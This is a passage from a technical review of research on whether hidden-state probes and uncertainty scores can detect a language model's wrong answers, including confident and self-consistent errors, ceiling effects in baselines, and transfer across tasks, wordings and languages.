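The probe may have been detecting how early each answer reached its conclusion. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner in 78% of them. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the others.

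The result is also limited to one task and one version of the model. The probe chose correctly in 53% of 253 grade-school mathematics pairs and in 57% of 102 logic pairs from a closely related model, both consistent with guessing.

Unlike a solution to a logic puzzle, a short factual answer contains no reasoning that could reveal haste. In Gekhman and colleagues' test on facts, a probe did better than chance, but a classifier that saw only the text of the question and answer did not. For facts, the visible text therefore doesn't seem to explain what the probe detected, although the classifier didn't have the token probabilities.

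### Adding hidden states to a strong baseline

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, gave their baseline the token probabilities and much else. They measured what hidden states added to it:

conditional gain = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

If the baseline scores 0.80 and adding hidden states raises the score to 0.83, the conditional gain is 0.03, however well hidden states score on their own.

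The baseline combined five kinds of information:

- the answer itself, such as the chosen letter
- surface features such as length and format
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples
- the question

Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of five kinds of information, then trained another to combine the five scores. To measure the gain from hidden states, they added a sixth score from a probe on those states. Reducing each kind of information to one score prevents the thousands of numbers in a hidden state from outweighing the rest. Earlier versions of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* had this problem because they compressed simple features together with 24,576 hidden-state numbers. In one test the simple features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the "combined" probe was in effect a hidden-state probe.

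Both tasks were about cybersecurity. One was a multiple-choice test. In the other, which Li and colleagues call open recall, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue identifier. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier that didn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong technique counted as right. This task therefore tests for invented identifiers more than for factual accuracy.

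| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Conditional gain | Share of the gap to 1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, open recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 | 24% |
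| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice, fuller text baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

All the gains are statistically significant. Hidden states alone tracked accuracy much better on open recall than on multiple choice, but they added far less to what the question and answer already show on open recall.

This is a ceiling effect. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the hidden states could add at most 0.011 to a baseline of 0.989, however much information they contain. The baseline was high because the same identifiers appeared in the training and test data, and a classifier could learn which ones were real. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. When Li and colleagues found a better way to read Qwen's hidden states, the hidden states' AUROC on this task rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the conditional gain rose only from 0.002 to 0.004.

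Hidden states closed a broadly similar share of the remaining gap on both tasks (last column). The shares for open recall are imprecise, since Qwen's could be anywhere from about 5% to 25%, but another test supports the same explanation. Li and colleagues divided the identifiers into five blocks and tested each block with classifiers trained on the other four. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809, and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.029, as large as on multiple choice. They also changed how they labelled the answers for this test, so the comparison isn't perfect.

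A weak baseline inflates the gain from hidden states. Removing token probabilities and agreement from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline lowered its score from 0.820 to 0.568 and raised the conditional gain from 0.029 to 0.257. The final detector was worse, at 0.825 instead of 0.849. A paper that reported only the gain could make hidden states look about nine times as valuable by leaving out information that users may already have.

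Llama shows a milder version of this effect when the text baseline includes its full response. Qwen usually answered with a single letter, but Llama wrote an explanation, which the original baseline ignored. Adding that explanation to the baseline reduced Llama's gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Adding Qwen's full response made almost no difference.

The gains might shrink further with a better baseline. This one represented text as a bag of words and measured agreement among samples without semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT. For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, token probabilities and agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.826, slightly better than all five scores combined. Adding hidden states and the rest of the baseline to those two raised it by 0.023. A better probe might increase the gains, but the more flexible ones that Li and colleagues tried on the same task didn't.

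A probe needs one response to each multiple-choice question, whereas the baseline used six. Hidden states alone matched or beat the whole baseline on multiple choice, so a probe could replace repeated sampling with less compute, even when adding it to the baseline helps little. Once the samples exist, an early probe may be redundant. In the looped-model study, the probe on the first 48 tokens made no measurable difference to decisions about which answers to withhold when the baseline already included four finished answers and how far they agreed.

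### What remains after difficulty

A high AUROC on a mixed set of questions is weak evidence that a model has assessed its own answer. For factual recall, a model's hidden states seem to hold some information specific to that model. General difficulty can't easily explain why a model's own states predicted accuracy better than its peers' states did in all nine comparisons on factual disagreements, or why Gekhman and colleagues' probe could tell right answers from wrong ones when the wording alone didn't distinguish them. For mathematics, a peer's states predicted success at least as well as the model's own in nearly every comparison, so there is no good evidence that the states hold model-specific information before the model starts to reason.

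It is less clear whether the model's output already contains this remaining information. The peer comparison and Kazei's text classifiers left out token probabilities. Li and colleagues included them, but their only measure of the question's difficulty was a bag-of-words classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.578 on Qwen's multiple-choice answers. Hidden states represent a question far better than a bag of words does, so part of the 0.03 to 0.06 gain on multiple choice could still come from information about the question's difficulty.

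A more decisive experiment would compare right and wrong answers to the same factual question. It would start with a baseline of the answer's text, token probabilities, P(True) and agreement among samples, then measure how much the model's own hidden states and a peer model's hidden states each added. None of these five studies combined the controls this way, and only two included any model with more than 10 billion parameters.

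## Can any proxy catch an error the model is confident about?

Some proxies catch some of these errors, but none catches them reliably. Scores that measure only uncertainty fail almost by definition, because a confident error gets the same score as a confident right answer. Probes on hidden states beat chance, with AUROCs from about 0.6 to above 0.9, depending largely on which errors the researchers chose to test. A second model's hidden states can be more useful for detecting these errors than the first model's own.

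### Why uncertainty scores fail

Suppose a test contains only wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample. Each has a semantic entropy of 0, so a right answer can tie with it but never look more certain. If the model repeats 80% of its right answers every time and varies the other 20%,

AUROC = ½ × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.40

The result can't exceed 0.5, and drawing more samples doesn't help.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected errors of this kind from four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all meant the same thing. A model can meet this criterion without being completely certain. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, at which the model in the earlier example, which assigns 73% to "Sydney" and 27% to "Canberra", would write "Sydney" 88% of the time and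 have about a 15% chance of writing it 15 times in a row.

They compared these errors with an equal number of errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two datasets, one of trivia questions and one of science questions.

| Proxy | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
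| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe combined with a second model's probe | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was the best untrained score on errors that varied across samples and the worst on self-consistent ones. The limit of 0.5 is exact only if the score uses the same samples that defined the errors. The probe was also less accurate on self-consistent errors but stayed well above chance. A probe that had learned only to detect consistency would have scored 0.5 or less on them, so this one must have used some other signal. That signal may have been the difficulty or subject of the question, because the right and wrong answers belonged to different questions.

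In the last row, a second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on the second model's hidden states provides another score. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Used alone, a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.813, and one on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.874. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination of the two scores gave no weight to the first model's own probe.

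This works because models tend to make different confident errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A second model may be a user's most practical defence, but a score computed from that model's hidden states is closer to a second opinion than to self-assessment.

Scaling up doesn't seem to remove the problem. Tan and colleagues counted errors in Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so, so their share of all errors grew. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), consistent but wrong answers apparently made up about 5% of the self-consistency test for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

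Models can also make confident errors when they have the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of such errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that the same high-certainty errors recur across different settings, so they aren't random.

### Hidden states and common misconceptions

The best evidence that hidden states help comes from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Cho and colleagues compared hidden-state probes with P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy on four models. The probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for the other three measures.

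Two of the four models were versions of GPT-2 with 124 and 355 million parameters, and models that small can't be expected to judge their own answers sensibly. The results for the other two are more informative. P(True) reached 0.53 for Mistral-7B and 0.64 for Qwen2-7B, while the probes reached 0.92 and 0.94, respectively.

On ordinary questions, the advantage nearly disappeared. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2-7B, using centroid distance instead of a probe.

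| Proxy | TruthfulQA | Science questions | Fact-checking claims | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| Centroid distance | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.914 |

P(True) works well on three of the four datasets, so a faulty prompt can't easily explain its failure on misconceptions. The size of that failure is uncertain because the paper reports Qwen2-7B's P(True) on TruthfulQA as 0.64 in one comparison and 0.48 in the other, which makes the gap either about 0.30 or about 0.45.

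Cho and colleagues attribute the gap to models repeating misconceptions confidently, so that anything computed from the output reflects the misconception. Average semantic entropy was low for both right answers (0.060) and wrong ones (0.115). The test is also a poor fit for semantic entropy, which normally gives both answers to a question the same score.

Labels explain only part of the probes' lead. CCS, which uses a rule of logic instead of labels, reached 0.85 for Mistral-7B and 0.80 for Qwen2-7B, well above every output-side score for those models. The hidden states of these two models therefore contain information about misconceptions that P(True) doesn't recover. It is still unknown whether the hidden states contain this information when the model itself makes the mistake.

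### Errors that resemble factual recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, regardless of whether what it recalls is correct. In their example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association helps a model complete a sentence about where Obama studied, but it can also lead the model to say he was born in Chicago.

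One study gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, and took each model's greedy completion. To sort the errors, the researchers ran each sentence again while blocking attention from the later tokens to the person's name. If this changed the predicted probabilities a lot, the answer had depended on the name.

The measure of change was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows the more they differ. An error was "associated" if its divergence exceeded the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's numbers were similar.

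They then trained probes to separate right answers from one kind of error at a time, using 1,000 of each for training and 200 of each for testing. The table gives AUROCs, including those from a smaller test of agreement among five sampled answers.

| Proxy | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
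| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every proxy detected unassociated errors well and associated errors badly. The hidden states show the same pattern. At layer 25 of Llama, unassociated errors formed their own cluster, while associated errors overlapped almost completely with correct answers.

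The sorting rule produces part of this result. It selects errors that depend on the name more than the average right answer does, so any score that reflects dependence on the name will have trouble telling them from right answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, and note that changing the hidden states directly also affected right answers and associated errors in similar ways. The last-token probe's scores of 0.69 and 0.63 are evidence against the strongest reading of their claim, because a probe would have scored about 0.5 or less on these errors if hidden states reflected only recall.

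Associated errors were only 16% of Llama's errors, but they were concentrated among the subjects people are likely to ask about. They made up about 1% of errors on subjects whose Wikipedia pages had the fewest readers and about 29% on those with the most. A rule of trusting answers about famous people would therefore miss these errors.

Training a model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. But it refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, slightly below the 29.5% refusal rate for questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of the questions that had led to such errors.

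### Planting a false association

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested the role of associations by building them into training data. They wrote profiles of 20,000 invented people, with attributes such as birth city and employer, and trained small models on texts about half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise the attribute was random. The texts contained no false statements at any value of ρ.

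Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but nearly all, including linear probes, became much worse as ρ rose to 0.9. The same thing happened when the researchers added the profiles to the training of an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The reason is easy to see for a person who isn't in the training texts. When ρ is 0.9, guessing the attribute that usually goes with the surname is right at least 90% of the time, so a well-trained model should make that guess confidently. If two such people share a surname but only one fits the pattern, nothing the model has learned indicates which one, so no reading of its internals can separate the right guess from the wrong one. At best, a proxy could detect that both people are unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified type of model, that any model that generalizes well must rely on such patterns. Unknown cases would be easy to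 detect in a model that only memorized its training examples, but that model would be useless for anything new.

They looked for the same effect in existing models on SimpleQA's difficult factual questions. As a rough measure of association, they counted how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, both stated confidence and agreement among ten answers rose with this measure. For two open-weight models of 20 and 30 billion parameters, every detector became less accurate as it increased, and most were barely better than chance on the most strongly associated fifth of the answers. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiment with invented people, because strongly associated answers may also differ from the rest in other ways.

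### Do the findings conflict?

Probes reached 0.80 to 0.94 on misconceptions in one study and only 0.58 to 0.69 on associated errors in the other. These results are compatible because the studies tested different things.

Cho and colleagues supplied both the right answer and the misconception. Many of these misconceptions weren't the model's own errors, since Qwen2-7B got 44% of the questions right when it wrote its own answers. Cheang and colleagues used only errors the model had made.

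The kind of falsehood may also matter. Web pages and books often repeat a popular misconception to correct it, so training text may effectively label it as false, but no such text exists for a wrong guess about the name of somebody's mother. A model's hidden states could then mark a sentence as a familiar myth, which would explain why probes do so well on TruthfulQA. None of these experiments tested this hypothesis.

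As described earlier, centroid distance's AUROC dropped sharply on commonsense answers that Qwen2-7B chose itself. This is partial evidence that supplied answers are easier to classify as right or wrong. But those questions aren't about misconceptions, and the test didn't look at confident errors separately.

However, the difference between supplied and generated answers can't be the whole explanation. Models had also generated the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues collected, yet probes detected those errors with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86. Repeating an error is different from relying on a false association. Agreement among answers still scored 0.62 on associated errors, so the models can't have repeated all of them every time.

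The probes also differed in placement. Cheang and colleagues probed the last layer, although middle layers usually work better, and apparently used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written an answer. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal in the tokens of the answer itself. A better-placed probe might therefore catch more associated errors, but this is also untested.

Researchers could settle much of this question with one experiment. They would collect a model's confident errors on TruthfulQA, have people grade them, and test whether a probe detects them as well as it detects misconceptions that the same model avoids. If the probe detected only the avoided misconceptions, its high scores on TruthfulQA would be weak evidence that it measures the model's self-assessment.

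### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Another approach is to train a model to recognize its own errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, did this with ten open-weight models, mostly of 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, with different topics for training and testing. Each model predicted its accuracy before answering, a form of P(I know). They trained a linear probe together with small added weights inside the model, which makes the method more powerful than an ordinary probe.

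Accuracy here means the probability that the original model puts on the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − entropy ÷ ln(number of options)

Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its entropy is 0.168 nats, so its consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386 = 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if that option is wrong, but its consistency is 0.88 in both cases.

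Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions. After training, the correlation between predicted and true accuracy was 0.73. But on science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on medical questions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictions were much too high on many questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, even when true accuracy was close to zero.

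On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test questions were easy multiplication problems, which closely resemble the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training set. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The further a question was from the training data, the more the prediction resembled consistency instead of accuracy.

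The order in which the models learned supports the same conclusion. On science and medicine, they first learned to predict their consistency. With more training, they learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions, but this didn't carry over to the test topics. Yax and colleagues compare this to an outside observer who has watched someone answer questions on a subject and knows how well that person usually does. Consistency is a property of the model itself, so a model can estimate it on any subject.

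When the researchers retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network, the probe's predictions still followed consistency, so it hadn't simply picked up consistency from the output probabilities. But accuracy's advantage on arithmetic almost vanished.

On unfamiliar subjects, training of this kind may therefore produce another uncertainty score that, like semantic entropy, misses errors the model makes consistently. That would still be useful, since confident answers are usually right. But this conclusion doesn't fit all the evidence. Probes that Tan and colleagues trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse, still detected self-consistent errors with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.79, which a pure consistency score couldn't do. Those probes used the model's answer as well as the question, and the two datasets may have been fairly similar. Either difference could explain the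 better result, but neither study tested them.

### A logical limit on truth probes

Jansma (2026) argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe could classify every sentence correctly. For any probe, there can be a sentence stating that the probe will classify that very sentence as false. Classifying it as false makes it true, and classifying it as true makes it false, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument follows Tarski's proof that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of its own truth. Allowing scores between 0 and 1 gives the ordinary liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", a consistent score of ½, but a sentence stating that its own score is below ½ brings the paradox back. A probe could still be right about every capital city, because whether Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't depend on the probe's output. Jansma's own small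 probe on Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences, classified 34 of 36 ordinary sentences correctly. Logic alone doesn't make confident factual errors undetectable, and the difficulty with them comes from what models learn.

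## Do the proxies still work on new subjects, wordings and long answers?

The proxies often don't work in these cases. A probe trained on one kind of question can score near or below chance on another, though training on several datasets reduces this drop in accuracy. Unusual wording weakens both probes and P(True), even when researchers retrain the probes on the altered text. A probe trained in French works fairly well in some other languages. On long answers, probes match the best methods based on repeated sampling with about a hundredth of the computation, but it's unclear whether they beat simple token probabilities.

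### From one task to another

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets, ranging from trivia and arithmetic to the tone of film reviews, and tested it on the others. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the lowest logit in the exact answer, which needs no training, did about as well on most of the new datasets. The AUROCs are therefore weak evidence of a general signal for truth. The probes beat the logit mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions or different tests of common sense.

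Even these scores overstate how well the probes work on new tasks. Orgad and colleagues counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, because a probe that is consistently backwards still provides information. But a user with no marked answers for the new task wouldn't know to reverse its scores.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar pattern with seven datasets and three open-weight models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions, but not well between these and the biology or mathematics questions. The weights of most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The main exception was the pair trained on two general-knowledge datasets, which had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well between those datasets.

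Individual neurons, the units inside a model's feed-forward networks, give mixed results too. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), which covers six subjects, reports that classifiers based on selected neurons had an average AUROC of 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) is more positive. In one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, all six transfers among three question-answering datasets beat chance, though that is a low standard.

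### How a probe can do worse than chance

A probe that scores below 0.5 on new data may have missed a strong signal. Suppose hidden states contain two numbers and a probe uses only the first, so its weights are (1, 0). In a new dataset, wrong answers centre on (0, 0) and right answers on (−1, 12). Within each group, both numbers follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The best direction for the new data is (−1, 12), and its cosine similarity with the old direction is

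−1 ÷ √(1² + 12²) = −0.08

A probe fitted to the new data would separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Nearly all the difference between them is in the second number, which the old probe doesn't use. The first number is slightly lower on average for right answers, so the old probe's AUROC is 0.24. It would be 0.5 if the two probes' directions were exactly perpendicular.

Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA's misconceptions and tested them on HaluEval, a dataset of questions with supporting passages and true or invented answers. These probes had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the hidden states contained an excellent signal, but the TruthfulQA probes used the wrong direction. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08.

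Negation can completely reverse how a probe ranks true and false statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on versions containing "not". In layers 4 to 10, the probes separated the original statements nearly perfectly but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones. One possible reason is that early layers encode whether two things belong together. "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" still pairs Canberra with Australia, so a probe that relies on the pairing classifies it as true. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled negation well.

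### Training on several datasets

If one dataset gives a misleading direction, adding others should help, because a direction that fits all of them is more likely to reflect what they share. Cho and colleagues tested this on science questions, commonsense questions and claims for fact-checking. They trained probes first on TruthfulQA alone, then on several datasets together, leaving out the one they tested on. The table gives average AUROCs for six of their eight models.

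| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Joint training helped all five instruction-tuned models considerably and the GPT-2 models very little. The GPT-2 models were all small and without instruction tuning, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and tuning. Qwen2-7B's result was not far below the 0.91 to 0.97 that centroid distance reached when Cho and colleagues fitted it directly to each of these datasets.

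Azizian and colleagues got a much less encouraging result. When they trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, it performed much worse than a probe trained on the seventh. A more complex probe, which could route inputs among 16 small networks, did no better.

The results may conflict because Cho and colleagues supplied right and wrong answers, while Azizian and colleagues used answers the models had generated. On generated answers, a probe can do well by detecting difficult questions, and the signs of difficulty may differ between biology and arithmetic. For instance, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' question-only probes worked on trivia but not on grade-school word problems. Neither study ran both kinds of answers through the same models and datasets, which a clean comparison would require.

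*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that hidden states contain both general and specialised truth signals. Its probes carried over well between most kinds of truth and falsehood, but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Training on every kind together restored good performance, so a shared direction must exist. But because that training included the kinds used in the test, the result doesn't show that a researcher could find the shared direction without examples from the new domain.

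A version of cosine similarity that accounts for how the data vary in each direction predicted 98% of the variation in transfer between domains. Ordinary cosine similarity explained only 35% of the variation in Azizian and colleagues' experiments. As the example with (−1, 12) shows, a small overlap between two nearly perpendicular directions can still have a large effect.

Another option is to give the probe different inputs. *TriLens* (2026) applies the model's output matrix to the hidden states at every layer, as if each layer were the last, and measures the entropy of the resulting token probabilities. Across 12 transfers among four datasets, its average AUROC was 0.848, compared with 0.678 for Azaria and Mitchell's hidden-state classifier. Moving to a new dataset lowered its AUROC by about 0.06 and the classifier's by 0.10. This fits Srey and colleagues' finding that raw hidden states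 lose much of their advantage on a new type of question. But *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained both a new kind of probe and an ordinary linear one on two datasets, and neither transferred reliably to a third.

Poor transfer also makes it hard to choose a cutoff. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep probes from accepting more than 30% of wrong answers on a new dataset. With the default cutoff, the probes accepted 34% on average and at least 69% in the worst fifth of tests. The most cautious method reduced the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

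### Typos, word order and translation

A probe may fail on altered text because of the data it was trained on, or because the model represents the fact differently when the text changes. Researchers can tell which by training a new probe on the altered text. If the new probe works, the model's hidden states still contained the information and the old probe used the wrong direction. If the new probe also fails, the hidden states probably separate true from false less well than they did on the original text.

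Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used this approach on ten open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, plus question-and-answer pairs from three other datasets, and altered them in several ways:

- They added typos and stray punctuation, in increasing amounts.
- They rearranged the words to resemble the speech of Yoda in *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
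- They translated the text into French and Spanish by machine.
- They negated the statements and reversed the labels.

They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the altered text was to each model. They checked this measure with the OLMo models, whose training data is public, and confirmed that statements with high perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in that data.

The paper then compares a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True). On the original true-false statements, all three had AUROCs of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B. All three fell as perplexity rose, and P(True) fell fastest, with a slope of −0.64, compared with −0.46 for the neural network and −0.43 for the linear probe. These slopes are on a rescaled measure and don't translate directly into points of AUROC. They are also better for comparing proxies within one test than for judging the size of the loss,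 because the paper gives both −1.76 and −0.53 for what appears to be the same model and probe on MMLU's exam questions.

The researchers retrained the probes for every alteration, so a mismatch between training and test wording can't explain the decline. The decline was at least as steep on MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly as on the full set, so it wasn't limited to questions the model had gotten wrong.

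A neural-network probe trained on negated statements did about as well as one trained on the originals. So when a probe trained on plain statements fails on negated ones, the cause is its training data, whereas much of the failure on typos and odd word order seems to come from the model.

That conclusion calls for some caution, because a typo in a rare name can make a statement ambiguous even to a person, and a failed probe doesn't prove that the model has lost the information. With the neural-network probe, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the steepest decline of all. But P(True) became slightly more stable as the Llama models grew, and it should have become less stable if larger models had more fragile knowledge. The probe may instead have been easier to overfit on the larger model because its hidden states are longer.

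Haller and colleagues also acknowledge that their alterations are mostly unnatural. They didn't test ordinary paraphrases, because these are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning. Cho and colleagues' probes worked well on reworded answers, but the rewordings were very mild. It is still fairly uncertain how much ordinary rephrasing matters.

### False statements a model might write

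Azaria and Mitchell's false statements were often absurd, so a probe trained on them might fail on realistic errors. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) closely reproduced the original results, then made the task harder in two ways.

In the first, they replaced the random false statements with plausible ones. For a statement such as one naming a city's country, they inserted each alternative from the dataset and measured the sentence's perplexity. They kept a fact only if the true version was among the 10% of versions with the lowest perplexity, a rough sign that the model knew it. They then drew the false version from alternatives whose perplexity was at most about 10% higher than the true version's.

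In the second, they used the model's own answers. They asked each trivia question ten times and kept those the model answered correctly about half the time. GPT-4o mini marked the answers. The table gives the classifier's average accuracy at the best layer. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Llama-2-7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original statements | Original statements | 83% | 71% |
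| Original statements | Plausible statements | 74% | 65% |
| Plausible statements | Plausible statements | 77% | 64% |
| Model's own answers | Model's own answers | 59% | 58% |

The classifier scored 6 to 9 percentage points lower on plausible statements, and retraining recovered little or none of the loss. It still did much better than guessing, even though the false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so its output didn't depend only on how probable a sentence was.

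On the models' own answers, the classifier did only slightly better than guessing. The training data can't be the main problem, since it came from the same model and the same kind of question. The selection of questions probably matters more. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, it has no settled answer for a probe to find, and the question's difficulty can't help the probe tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

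The classifier may also have been at a disadvantage because it used the last token instead of the exact answer. Both models are old and fairly weak, so 59% isn't necessarily a limit for current ones.

### From French to other languages

Translation is a more natural test of new wording than typos. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a linear probe on a model's French answers and tested it in five other languages without retraining it. The probe learned a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers. They used two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters each and two sets of questions, and GPT-4.1 models marked the answers.

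The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-8B on MKQA, a set of short factual questions with human translations. The probe trained on French scored 0.82 on French questions.

| Proxy | Spanish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained in French | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Probe trained in the test language | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Centroids from French answers | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Sequence probability | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
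| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

In Spanish and Russian, the French probe did as well as one trained in the test language. It lost 0.08 in English, 0.09 in Polish and 0.23 in Japanese. A Japanese-trained probe did very well, so the model's hidden states did separate right answers from wrong ones in Japanese. The French centroids also worked in Japanese, so the French data contained a usable direction that the French probe missed. The centroids' advantage didn't carry over to the other set of questions, where they scored 0.52 in Japanese and the French probe scored 0.72.

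These results seem to conflict with those of Haller and colleagues, whose retrained probes did much worse after translation into French and Spanish. Machine translation may have introduced errors into the short statements they used, while people translated the MKQA questions. The models also wrote their own answers in MKQA, so they weren't given awkwardly translated ones.

Sequence probability, which needs no training, ranked the answers about as well as the French probe in Spanish and Russian, and much better in Japanese. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.16 to 0.20 in these three languages, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for sequence probability. P(True) had a lower ECE than the probe, at 0.12 to 0.19, but apparently only because it was close to zero for nearly every answer and the model was right just 12% to 18% of the time.

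Ranking generally got worse as the test language became less like the training language, while calibration depended more on whether the model was about equally accurate in both. A probe trained in a language where the model gets 40% of answers right will tend to give scores that are too high in a language where it gets only 20% right, even if the probe ranks the answers well. A small set of marked answers in the new language could correct this.

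### Single claims in long answers

A biography can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so one score for the whole text isn't much use. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, scored each claim separately:

1. The model writes one answer of up to 512 tokens.
2. GPT-4o mini splits it into self-contained claims, replacing words such as "he" with the person's name.
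3. A model reads each claim on its own, and the researchers save the hidden state of the last token.
4. A probe turns that hidden state into a probability that the claim is true.

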